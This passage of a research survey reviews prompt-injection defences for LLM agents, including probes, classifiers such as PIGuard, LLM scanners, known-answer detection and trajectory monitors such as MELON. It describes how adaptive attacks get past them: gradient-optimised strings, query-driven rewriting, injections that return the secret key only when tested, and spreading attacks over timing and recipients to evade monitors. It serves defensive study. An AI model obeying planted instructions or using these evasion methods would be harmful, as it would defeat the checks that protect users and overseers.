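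They compared the probe with token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token as it writes the tool call. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 14B, the model with the largest change.

| Condition | Hidden-state probe | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 |
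| Poisoned tools | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 |

Under system override, the probe did worse than chance, while entropy remained as useful as before. But the probe did not get worse under ordinary prompt injection, and it was not very accurate even without an attack. Only six of the study's 72 comparisons were statistically significant after correction, all of them for this model under system override. These results are a reason to test such probes under attack, but they do not show that the probes generally fail there. Entropy is a simpler alternative that defenders could try first, since computing it requires only the model's output probabilities.

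### Exposure and obedience

Even a probe that detects injections perfectly may not predict whether the agent will obey them. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a finding by Dong and colleagues about 634 turns in which a probe detected an injection that Qwen3 8B had received. In 47 percent of these turns, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but did not defend against it. In another 31 percent, it did not mention the risk.

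Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest one reason for this gap. They found the direction in the hidden state that best represents the difference between instructions and data, then changed only the part of the state along that direction. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen 2.5 7B, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases. The text's role as instruction or data was already readable before the change began to affect the choice, so a probe can read information at a layer where changing it has little effect on the action. The replacement values came from prompts that asked for a different tool, not from prompts where the text had a different role, so the experiment does not prove that the role itself determines the choice.

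Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on the same inputs, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models. They recorded whether each attack succeeded, then measured how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless prompts.

The signals include Attention Tracker and the exposure probe of Dong and colleagues. PIShield is a linear probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The role probe measures how much the planted text resembles a system instruction inside the model. J-lens, a method from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use. The researchers used it here to look for attack-related concepts.

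| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may influence the answer without looking like an attack. The other three signals were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, which defenders most need to stop.

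Attention Tracker's strong result is compatible with its failure on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey used single prompts that clearly marked the boundary between the task and the outside content. That setting is closer than AgentDojo to the one Hung and colleagues designed Attention Tracker for.

Some of the difference between successful and failed attacks may come from their wording. To get more successes, the researchers added a sentence to some failed attacks that told the model to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. These attacks make up 41 percent of the successes for Gemma and 7 percent for Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about the same for both models, so the added sentence probably does not explain it. The exposure probe's advantage was much larger for Gemma, so the sentence could have contributed to it.

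### Acting on the signal

When their probe detected exposure, Dong and colleagues prompted the agent to consider the risk by inserting a short passage of reasoning about injections at the start of its reply. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced attack success for Qwen3 8B from 47 to 3 percent. The model completed 69 percent of clean tasks, compared with 66 percent without the defence. Inserting the passage at every turn was about as secure but reduced the completion rate to 54 percent. A false alarm adds some reasoning but does not stop the task.

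Predicting whether the model will follow an injection matters more when the system responds to an alarm by rejecting the input. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains two linear probes on attention ratios like those in AttnDA. One predicts whether an injection is present, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds.

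The two probes used largely different heads. For Qwen3 8B, the first used about 10 heads per task and the second typically used 100 to 300. The first detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but according to Gupta and Tembey, its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The second averaged 0.953.

In one test, Qwen3 8B had to classify the sentiment of 500 texts with planted instructions. It resisted the instructions in 322 texts without help. A monitor that rejected every injection would have blocked all 322, while BASIS blocked only about 40 of them. But BASIS also let through about 8 of the 178 attacks that succeeded.

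Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on four text tasks, such as translation and summarising, but not on agents with tools. An agent would be a harder case because it keeps the planted text in its context after the first reply. The second probe predicts only whether the model will follow the injection in its next response. Even if that prediction is correct, an injection that the model ignores at one step could still affect a later tool call, so BASIS would have to repeat its check before each action.

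## Scanning incoming text for instructions

The main alternative to monitoring a trajectory is to scan each observation before the agent reads it. A scanner is a program that checks whether a passage, such as an email or a web page, contains a planted instruction. It doesn't need access to the agent's model or action record, and it can stop an attack before the agent takes any step towards the attacker's goal. A trajectory monitor is worth the extra resources only if it catches attacks that a scanner misses.

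### Trained classifiers

The fastest scanners are small language models trained to label a passage as harmless or as an injection. Their best-known weakness is that they tend to react to single words. For example, "ignore" is common in attacks, so a scanner may flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier whose training reduces this bias. Its developers first released it as InjecGuard and renamed it because of licensing issues, according to its Hugging Face page. The details below come from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024).

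The developers trained the classifier on about 61,000 harmless passages and 16,000 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. The developers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless passages using random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

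To measure the effect, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless passages that each contain one to three suspicious words. Adding the extra training passages raised the share of NotInject that the classifier correctly accepted from 64 percent to 87 percent, and the classifier also caught slightly more attacks. The table compares PIGuard with other scanners.

| Scanner | Flagged, harmless with suspicious words | Flagged, other harmless text | Attacks caught | Time per passage |
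|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99% | 73% | 97% | 0.015 s |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 49% | 0.016 s |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% | 0.7 s |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0.015 s |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 13% | 9% | 79% | 7.9 s |

PIGuard performs almost as well as GPT-4o in a tiny fraction of the time. It flags ordinary harmless text about as often as harmless text with suspicious words, so those words no longer seem to be the main cause of its false alarms. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training passages and the NotInject passages in much the same way, which may make NotInject easier for PIGuard than for its competitors. Mozilla AI also ranked PIGuard first among the models it tested in a large experiment on open-source guardrails, according to the McKelvey School of Engineering's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*.

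Other defences have the same bias. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines language models trained to resist injections. Adding one suspicious token to a harmless input increased wrongful refusals by up to 50 percent.

### Asking a general language model

A defender can also ask an ordinary language model whether a passage contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for every tool result. If the model finds an injection, it also copies out the planted text. Ordinary software then finds and deletes that text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent can then continue the user's task with the cleaned passage.

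In one example, the user asks for a payment based on the most recent transaction, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the transaction history. PromptArmor removes the instruction but leaves the transactions, which the agent needs.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and four wordings of each attack. They calculated the false-positive rate per tool result. They counted an attack as successful if any of the four wordings worked, so the success rates are higher than in most AgentDojo studies.

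| Defence | False-positive rate | Injections missed | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
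| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| MELON | – | – | 3.2% | 58.6% |

GPT-4.1 is easy to hijack when it works as an agent, but it recognises almost every injection when asked whether a text contains one. Earlier attempts to use models as detectors had failed. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 caught every attack but also flagged between 15 and 93 percent of clean texts, depending on the task. Shi and colleagues attribute such failures to older models and careless prompts, and their own results support both explanations. GPT-3.5 missed 60 percent of injections until they added a definition of "prompt injection" to its prompt. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was nearly useless, while the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors.

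The low error rates apply to AgentDojo's standard attacks. Shi and colleagues also ran an automated search for wordings that would get past PromptArmor, and the best five succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases. But the same five succeeded in 37 percent of cases against an agent with no defence, compared with 70 percent for wordings from a search that ignored PromptArmor. These attacks were therefore fairly weak, and the test does not show how well PromptArmor would stop stronger ones.

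### Testing a passage with a secret key

Known-answer detection uses a language model's vulnerability to injections as a test. The scanner instructs a model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows, which is the passage being checked. If the passage is clean, the model should repeat the key because it has no other instruction to follow. If the passage contains an injection, the model may obey that instead and leave out the key, so the scanner treats a missing key as a sign of injection.

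In the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, the scanner worked well with GPT-4 against an attack that combined several tricks, missing at most 12 percent of these injections and flagging at most 7 percent of clean texts for any task. It did worse against some simpler attacks, missing up to 86 percent in one case. Most of the missed injections still hijacked the application, overriding the user's task but not the order to repeat the key.

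*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. The training simulates a game. An attacker looks for text that hijacks the agent's model while the detection model still repeats the key. The trainer then adjusts the detection model so that the key disappears for the attacker's text but remains for clean text. This is a minimax problem, because the trainer minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises:

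min over g { average of max over x′ [ −L(key, x′) − α · L(goal, x′) ] + β · average of L(key, x) }

Here g is the detection model, x′ is the attacked text and x is clean text. L(key, x) is −ln of the probability that the detection model outputs the key after reading x, so it is small when the key is likely. L(goal, x′) is −ln of the probability that the agent's model produces the output the attacker wants after reading x′. The settings α and β, both 1 by default, set the relative weights of the terms.

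Suppose the attacker finds a text that gives both the key and the attacker's goal a probability of 0.9, and the key also has a probability of 0.9 for clean text. Each L is then about 0.1, and the total is −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1. If training reduces the probability of the key for the attacker's best text to 0.01, L(key, x′) rises to 4.6 and the total falls to −4.6, as the trainer wants.

Solving this exactly is impractical, so DataSentinel alternates between simulating an attacker and training the detector for three rounds. The simulated attacker optimises only a short string placed before the planted instruction, and it has access to the key, which a real attacker would not know in advance. Training takes about three hours on one graphics processor, and each scan takes 1.6 seconds.

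Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. It flagged at most 1 percent of clean texts for any task and missed at most 7 percent of injections for any combination of tasks and existing attack. On AgentDojo, however, it missed nearly half of the injections, as the table above shows. Shi and colleagues probably tested it carefully, since three of DataSentinel's five designers also worked on PromptArmor. DataSentinel may have done worse on AgentDojo because the tool results there are quite unlike the short texts it was trained on.

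### Why more training does not fix the test

Known-answer detection also has a weakness in its basic design, described in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025). The test works only if a model that follows an injected instruction fails to output the key. But the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. The injected instruction can tell the model to output the key if the prompt contains the test, and to carry out the attacker's task if the model is running as the agent.

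Physical watermarks can similarly fail if the false readings depend on the secret signal. In known-answer detection, the attacker's text can easily make the output depend on the key.

The detection model can therefore miss an injection in two ways. It may ignore the injection and repeat the key as instructed, or it may follow an injection that leads it to output the key. DataSentinel's training makes the model more likely to follow injections, which reduces the first kind of miss but increases the risk of the second.

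Choudhary and colleagues confirmed that the second kind of miss occurs by running DataSentinel's detection model with 500 different keys. Their injection told the model to output the key followed by a particular word that the scanner's own instruction did not mention. The model output both in 94.8 percent of cases, so it was following the injection when it revealed the key.

They then tested complete attacks on the same seven text tasks. The attacks were handwritten and required no access to the model's weights. The table gives the range across tasks for DataSentinel and for the Mistral 7B model it was trained from.

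| Result | Mistral 7B without the training | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Ordinary injections missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
| Injections designed for this test missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

DataSentinel missed at least 87 percent of the specially designed injections for six of the attacker's seven tasks. The exception was summarising, the task used in its training. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the application's model, up to 89 percent of attempts both passed the scanner and achieved the attacker's goal.

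The comparison with the untrained model probably exaggerates the harm done by training. The untrained model rarely repeated the key even for clean text, so it flagged nearly everything, including attacks. But DataSentinel's own miss rates are clear evidence of the weakness. Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks with a similar aim, and DataSentinel caught almost all of them outside sentiment analysis, but a different wording was enough to reverse that result.

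Training on the new attack would not solve the problem, because an attacker can express the same idea in many other ways. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detector must not depend on obeying the text it checks. Removing that dependence makes the detection model an ordinary classifier, much like the one in PromptArmor.

### What scanners and trajectory monitors can detect

The scanner PromptArmor can delete an instruction before the agent reads it, whereas MELON can act only after the agent requests a tool call. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 also allowed fewer successful attacks than MELON and let the agent complete more tasks. For attacks that contain a recognisable instruction, a trajectory monitor therefore needs some advantage besides a low attack success rate.

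Monitoring an agent's trajectory can provide information about consequences. A scanner that reads only incoming text cannot show whether the agent would obey an instruction or what would happen next. It may flag text that the agent would ignore, and it may miss a polite request that leads the agent to send confidential files to a stranger. A monitor that checks tool calls can detect the stranger's address, however harmless the request looked.

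Scanners can miss attacks in practice, as EchoLeak showed when its email got past Microsoft's classifier. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2025, that worked in half of the tests when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI writes that scanners do not usually catch such fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie and the scanner often lacks the necessary context.

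### A bill with the wrong account number

The clearest limit of scanning is that it misses false information that contains no instruction, such as the bill on which an attacker changed only the account number. Changing the number is an observation attack but not a prompt injection, which Liu and colleagues define as planting an instruction, with or without accompanying data.

All three kinds of scanner have little evidence that the bill was altered. PIGuard receives the same text as in the genuine bill, except for a few digits. PromptArmor has no planted instruction to remove, and if it treated the bill's request for payment as an injection, it would do the same with the genuine bill. In known-answer detection, the account number doesn't conflict with the instruction to repeat the key, so the model should still repeat the key.

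Like a trajectory monitor, a scanner would need a trusted record of the supplier's real account number, which might come from an approved list or from earlier payments.

An invented example shows how much such a record helps. Of 100,000 bills, 100 have an altered account number. The altered numbers look genuine, so scanning the text leaves the probability of fraud at 1 in 1,000 for every bill. The payment software then compares each number with its records. All 100 altered bills conflict with the records, as do 2 percent of the 99,900 genuine bills, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

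| Bills | Number matches the record | Number conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 97,902 | 1,998 | 99,900 |
| Altered | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The software would hold 2,098 payments, about 1 in 21 of them fraudulent. Someone could then call the supplier to confirm the change, using a phone number from the records, since the attacker could also have altered the number on the bill. A new supplier has no record to compare with, so its first bill would need this kind of check even if it looked normal.

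## Attackers who know the detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a fixed set of attacks, such as the few wordings of planted instructions that come with AgentDojo. An adaptive attacker designs the attack to evade the detector, or tries many versions until one works. A high detection rate on fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will work against an adaptive attacker.

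Suppose a detector catches 98 percent of the possible wordings of a planted instruction. An attacker who picks one wording at random will usually fail. If the attacker can try n wordings, each with an independent 2 percent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a detector misses 2 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of evading it at least once in ten attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked, so the detector's average miss rate no longer predicts how often later attacks will evade it.

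Repeated attempts also help attackers against real models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100, so some test cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

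### What the attacker can observe

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector can only send attacks prepared in advance. An attacker with query access can submit text, observe the result and revise the text. This attacker may see only whether the attack worked, or may also see the agent's tool calls and the detector's score. An attacker with full access has the weights of both the agent's model and the detector, and can calculate how each change to the text affects their outputs.

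Attackers can realistically get full access to a detector, since anyone can download PIGuard and several other scanners. They can then test wordings on a private copy without the defender seeing the failed attempts.

The attacker's text must both get past the detector and make the agent do what the attacker wants. These two aims often conflict, as the following invented figures illustrate.

| Planted text | Passes the detector | Moves the agent if it passes | Attack succeeds |
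|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 2% | 60% | 1% |
| Faint hint | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Plausible request | 60% | 30% | 18% |

A detector can be useful even if attackers can get past it, as long as the text that gets past it is too weak to change what the agent does.

### Full access to small models

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker full access to two small agents, based on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and to eight defences. The attack adds a short string to the planted instruction and uses the models' gradients to choose its tokens. To fool a detector and the agent together, it minimises a weighted sum:

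L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to begin the attacker's tool call, and L_detect is small when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. Zhan and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. Producing each string took about half an hour on one GPU.

On 100 attack cases, the detection rate of ProtectAI's classifier fell from 61 percent to 1 percent with the Vicuna agent and to 10 percent with the Llama agent. The rate for a detector that prompted Vicuna to check whether the text contained an injection fell from 34 percent to zero. Another detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65 percent of the strings optimised without regard to it, which tend to be gibberish, but only 1 percent of those optimised to read more naturally.

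Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Ordinary attacks on the Llama agent succeeded only 9 percent of the time, even without a defence.

The attack was weaker when the goal required more than one action. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded 90 percent of the time with Vicuna and 87 percent with Llama when one harmful tool call was enough. When the agent had to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker, success fell to 68 percent with Vicuna and 57 percent with Llama, because Zhan and colleagues had optimised the strings only for the agent's first action. Longer inputs also made it harder to search for effective strings. In a small test on AgentDojo, where the inputs were almost four times as long, the attack succeeded in nine of 16 cases without a defence and in five of 16 against a language-model detector.

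### Hundreds of attempts, and human attackers

Few attackers have the weights of a commercial agent's model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) relied mostly on queries, with a much larger budget, to attack 12 published defences, six of which are detectors.

The tests on agents used an automated search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts based on the system's responses. When the defence was a scanner, the search also received the scanner's score. It could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 attack cases from AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column gives the median number of queries before the first success with Gemini, excluding cases where the search failed.

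| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 mini | Search, Llama 3.3 70B | Queries needed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 20 |

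On a fourth model, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, the search succeeded 64 percent of the time against PIGuard and 82 to 95 percent against the other detectors.

The fairest way to judge a detector is to run the same attack search with and without it. With Gemini, MELON lowered attack success by only 11 percentage points and raised the typical number of queries per attack from 13 to 20. PIGuard helped more, but it reduced the share of clean tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent.

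MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that reappear. With Llama, an adaptive search for attack text succeeded against MELON 76 percent of the time with no information about the detector and 95 percent with a full description of it. With the description, the search found text that made the model behave differently in the second run. The Llama figures may exaggerate MELON's weakness, because 23 percent of fixed attacks also got past it in this set-up, compared with 1.3 percent in its designers' own tests. But with Gemini and GPT-5 mini, MELON stopped every fixed attack and still failed against most adaptive ones.

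Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks against DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key. The attacks evaded the detector in every case and made the application perform the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about the same as without a defence.

More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which defences were active. They found 69 texts that succeeded against MELON and hundreds against the scanners.

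People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against each combination, while the search succeeded against 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded against 75 percent, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

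Most individual submissions failed. MELON reduced their success rate from 11.1 to 0.4 percent with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no clear difference with GPT-5 set to low reasoning (1.9 percent without MELON, 2.4 percent with it). A detector may therefore stop most casual attackers but still fail against persistent ones.

### A small budget and little feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who is more like an outsider planting text on a website or in a bill. This attacker doesn't know which defence is active and sees only how often the planted text succeeded over a group of different user requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro starts from attacks that other researchers have published. It compares the results of earlier attempts, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new version, with six attempts for each target.

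Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models. The table shows AgentDojo results for GPT-4o mini, the model whose results changed most. DataFilter is a language model that deletes injected instructions from tool results. The last four defences restrict the agent's actions instead of looking for malicious text. Progent allows only tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request, and DRIFT checks actions against a plan. ROPE blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted text, and CaMeL keeps retrieved text away from the planner.

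| Defence | Clean tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

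The other two defences only add reminders or markers around retrieved text, and AutoDojo succeeded against them 40 and 47 percent of the time. AutoDojo's success rate is sometimes lower than the fixed attack's because the researchers required new text even where a published attack worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was more effective.

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in this test, but more than a quarter of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it. In one example, AutoDojo's search produced a bill whose ordinary-looking payment details named the attacker's account. No sentence in the bill read like a command, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged and the agent paid it.

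AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard also depended on how much the user left to the retrieved text. It was 17 percent when the user specified the whole task, 31 percent when the agent had to look up details such as the amount, and 54 percent when the retrieved text determined the action itself. The last group contained only four user tasks. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 percent in all three groups.

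AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard depended heavily on the agent's model. It was 10.5 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 5.1 percent with GPT-5.4 mini, 4.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without any defence, so a low success rate with Claude is little evidence that a detector works.

Increasing the number of attempts from two to 12 raised success against PIGuard with GPT-4o mini only slightly, from 26.0 to 30.8 percent. Giving the search PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure reduced success from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. With this feedback, the search optimized for passing the filter and produced text that was less effective at changing the agent's behavior.

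Restricting the agent's actions works better against rewording because a forbidden tool call stays forbidden however the attacker phrases the request. But it often makes the agent less useful. On AgentDyn, a collection of more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate on clean tasks from 47 to 7 percent. ROPE kept it at 43 percent while AutoDojo succeeded 2.9 percent of the time, but four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, and two of them worked on PIGuard.

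### Strong defences or weak attacks

PromptArmor had low error rates even under an adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues tested it with AgentVigil, an automated fuzzing tool that repeatedly alters attack templates and keeps the successful ones. When AgentVigil ran directly against PromptArmor with GPT-4.1, the detector missed 2.3 percent of the resulting injections and flagged 0.7 percent of clean tool results.

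PromptArmor missed more injections (4.9 percent) when they used templates that AgentVigil had developed against undefended agents. None of those attacks succeeded, so evading the detector was again not enough to make the agent follow the injected instructions.

AutoDojo's results also suggest that AgentVigil is a fairly weak test. When Ma and colleagues gave several attack methods the same small budget against an undefended GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, while the older methods, including AgentVigil, succeeded at most 23.1 percent of the time. None of the three cross-defence studies tested PromptArmor. The most similar defence in AutoDojo is DataFilter, against which attack success rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent, but PromptArmor can use a much more capable model and might do better.

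Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The language model that writes Progent's policy is vulnerable to persuasion because it can widen the policy after reading tool results. The researchers wrote an attack that presents the harmful action as a necessary, already approved step. They ran the whole test three times.

| Tasks | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent |
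|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average. Narisetty and colleagues think this is because its milder wording also persuaded the agent less often. They used one handwritten attack and did not optimise it, so the result is limited evidence of Progent's robustness. The email and calendar tasks don't test Progent, because the model ignored those injections even without it. The authors' company also bases its security products on this kind of defence.

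Differences in attacker strength explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Against PIGuard on AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. Attacks found by a search with six attempts succeeded at most 28 percent of the time, and those found by a search with up to 800 attempts and detailed feedback succeeded 49 to 71 percent of the time. The studies also used different models for their agents, so attacker strength is not the only cause.

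PIGuard and Progent faced the same search on the same model in AutoDojo but performed very differently, so the type of defence seems to matter as well as the attacker's strength. The figures for Progent and DRIFT are only lower bounds, because the search ran against versions with a cheaper auxiliary model than the one used in the final test.

### What it costs to evade a trajectory monitor

An attacker controls every word of the planted text but does not directly control the agent's actions. In AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain count a run as hijacked only if at least one later action serves the attacker. A monitor that checks actions can therefore look for such an action, which the attacker cannot remove just by rewording the planted text.

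*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the statistics that detectors use, such as the number of steps, the variety of tools and the length of tool results. The attacker writes part of a tool result and so can set its length. The number of steps and the variety of tools depend on the agent's actions, which the attacker can influence only through the planted goal.

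| Part of the attack | What the attacker can vary | What the attacker cannot avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any phrasing or format | The agent must still act on it |
| Timing | An immediate action, or one in a later step or session | The instruction must stay in the agent's context or memory until then |
| Number of steps | One large action or several small ones | Some goals need several tools, such as one to find a file and another to send it |
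| Recipient | A stranger, a known contact or a similar-looking address | Money or data must reach a place where the attacker can collect it |
| Harm | Theft, deletion, a false record | At least one action must cause it |

Varying the timing and number of steps can defeat a monitor that judges each step separately. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) describes attacks in which each turn looks harmless but the sequence does not. One such pattern, "privilege drift", is a gradual shift from low-risk to high-risk tools.

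Spreading an attack over several steps makes it less likely to succeed, because every step has to work. If an attack needs five steps and the agent carries out each with a probability of 75 percent, all five succeed only 24 percent of the time. Zhan and colleagues found lower success rates for two-step thefts, which is consistent with this, although a search that optimised both steps might do better.

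Recipient checks can be harder for an attacker to get around. If a monitor reliably blocks payments to unknown accounts, a thief must take over an account the user already pays or get a false account into the approved records. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can avoid the check by, for example, deleting a folder, which involves no recipient.

Attackers can evade the detector with almost no effort when they only have to change the account number on a bill that the user wants to pay. Attacks that aim to mislead the user, for example with a false summary, may involve no harmful tool call.

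The attacker's text can also affect the monitor. DriftNet reads tool results and the agent's reasoning, so its input includes the planted text. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so planted text can reach it only if the agent copies that text into a call. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.930 for AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo runs, but the attacks in those runs did not adapt to it.

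### Which monitors have faced an adaptive attacker

The clearest adaptive test for control policies is the illusory attack of Franzmeyer and colleagues, which the prediction-based monitor PEDM could not reliably detect. The informed attacker in the robot tests of Xiong and colleagues was probably weak, and Hickling and colleagues did not test their drone detectors against an adaptive attack.

Among attribution monitors for language-model agents, MELON has faced the most determined attackers, and it did poorly, as reported above. AttriGuard did much better in an adaptive test run by its own designers. The same attack usually succeeded against MELON, so it was not simply weak. The three cross-defence studies did not include AttriGuard, CausalArmor or AgentWatcher.

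Attention Tracker detects injections by looking for the model's attention shifting to the planted text. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues found it missed 69 percent of ordinary injections on one collection of prompts. It missed 100 percent when the attack was adapted to evade it by changing only the characters that separate the injection from the surrounding text.

Monitors that read an agent's log have rarely been tested against adaptive attackers. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such monitors and found adaptive attackers in only one, that of Praetor. The evaluations of DriftNet, Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and TrajAD included none. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), which was not part of the audit, tests its monitor against adaptive attackers, some of whom can see feedback from the monitor's judge.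 However, those attackers write the user's prompts, so they have more direct control over the agent than someone who can only plant text in an email.

DriftNet's recall of 98 percent therefore applies only to attackers who ignore it. A proper adaptive test would let the attacker choose the wording, timing and recipient together, and measure how much harm they could still cause without raising an alarm.

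## False alarms, delay and response in deployed systems

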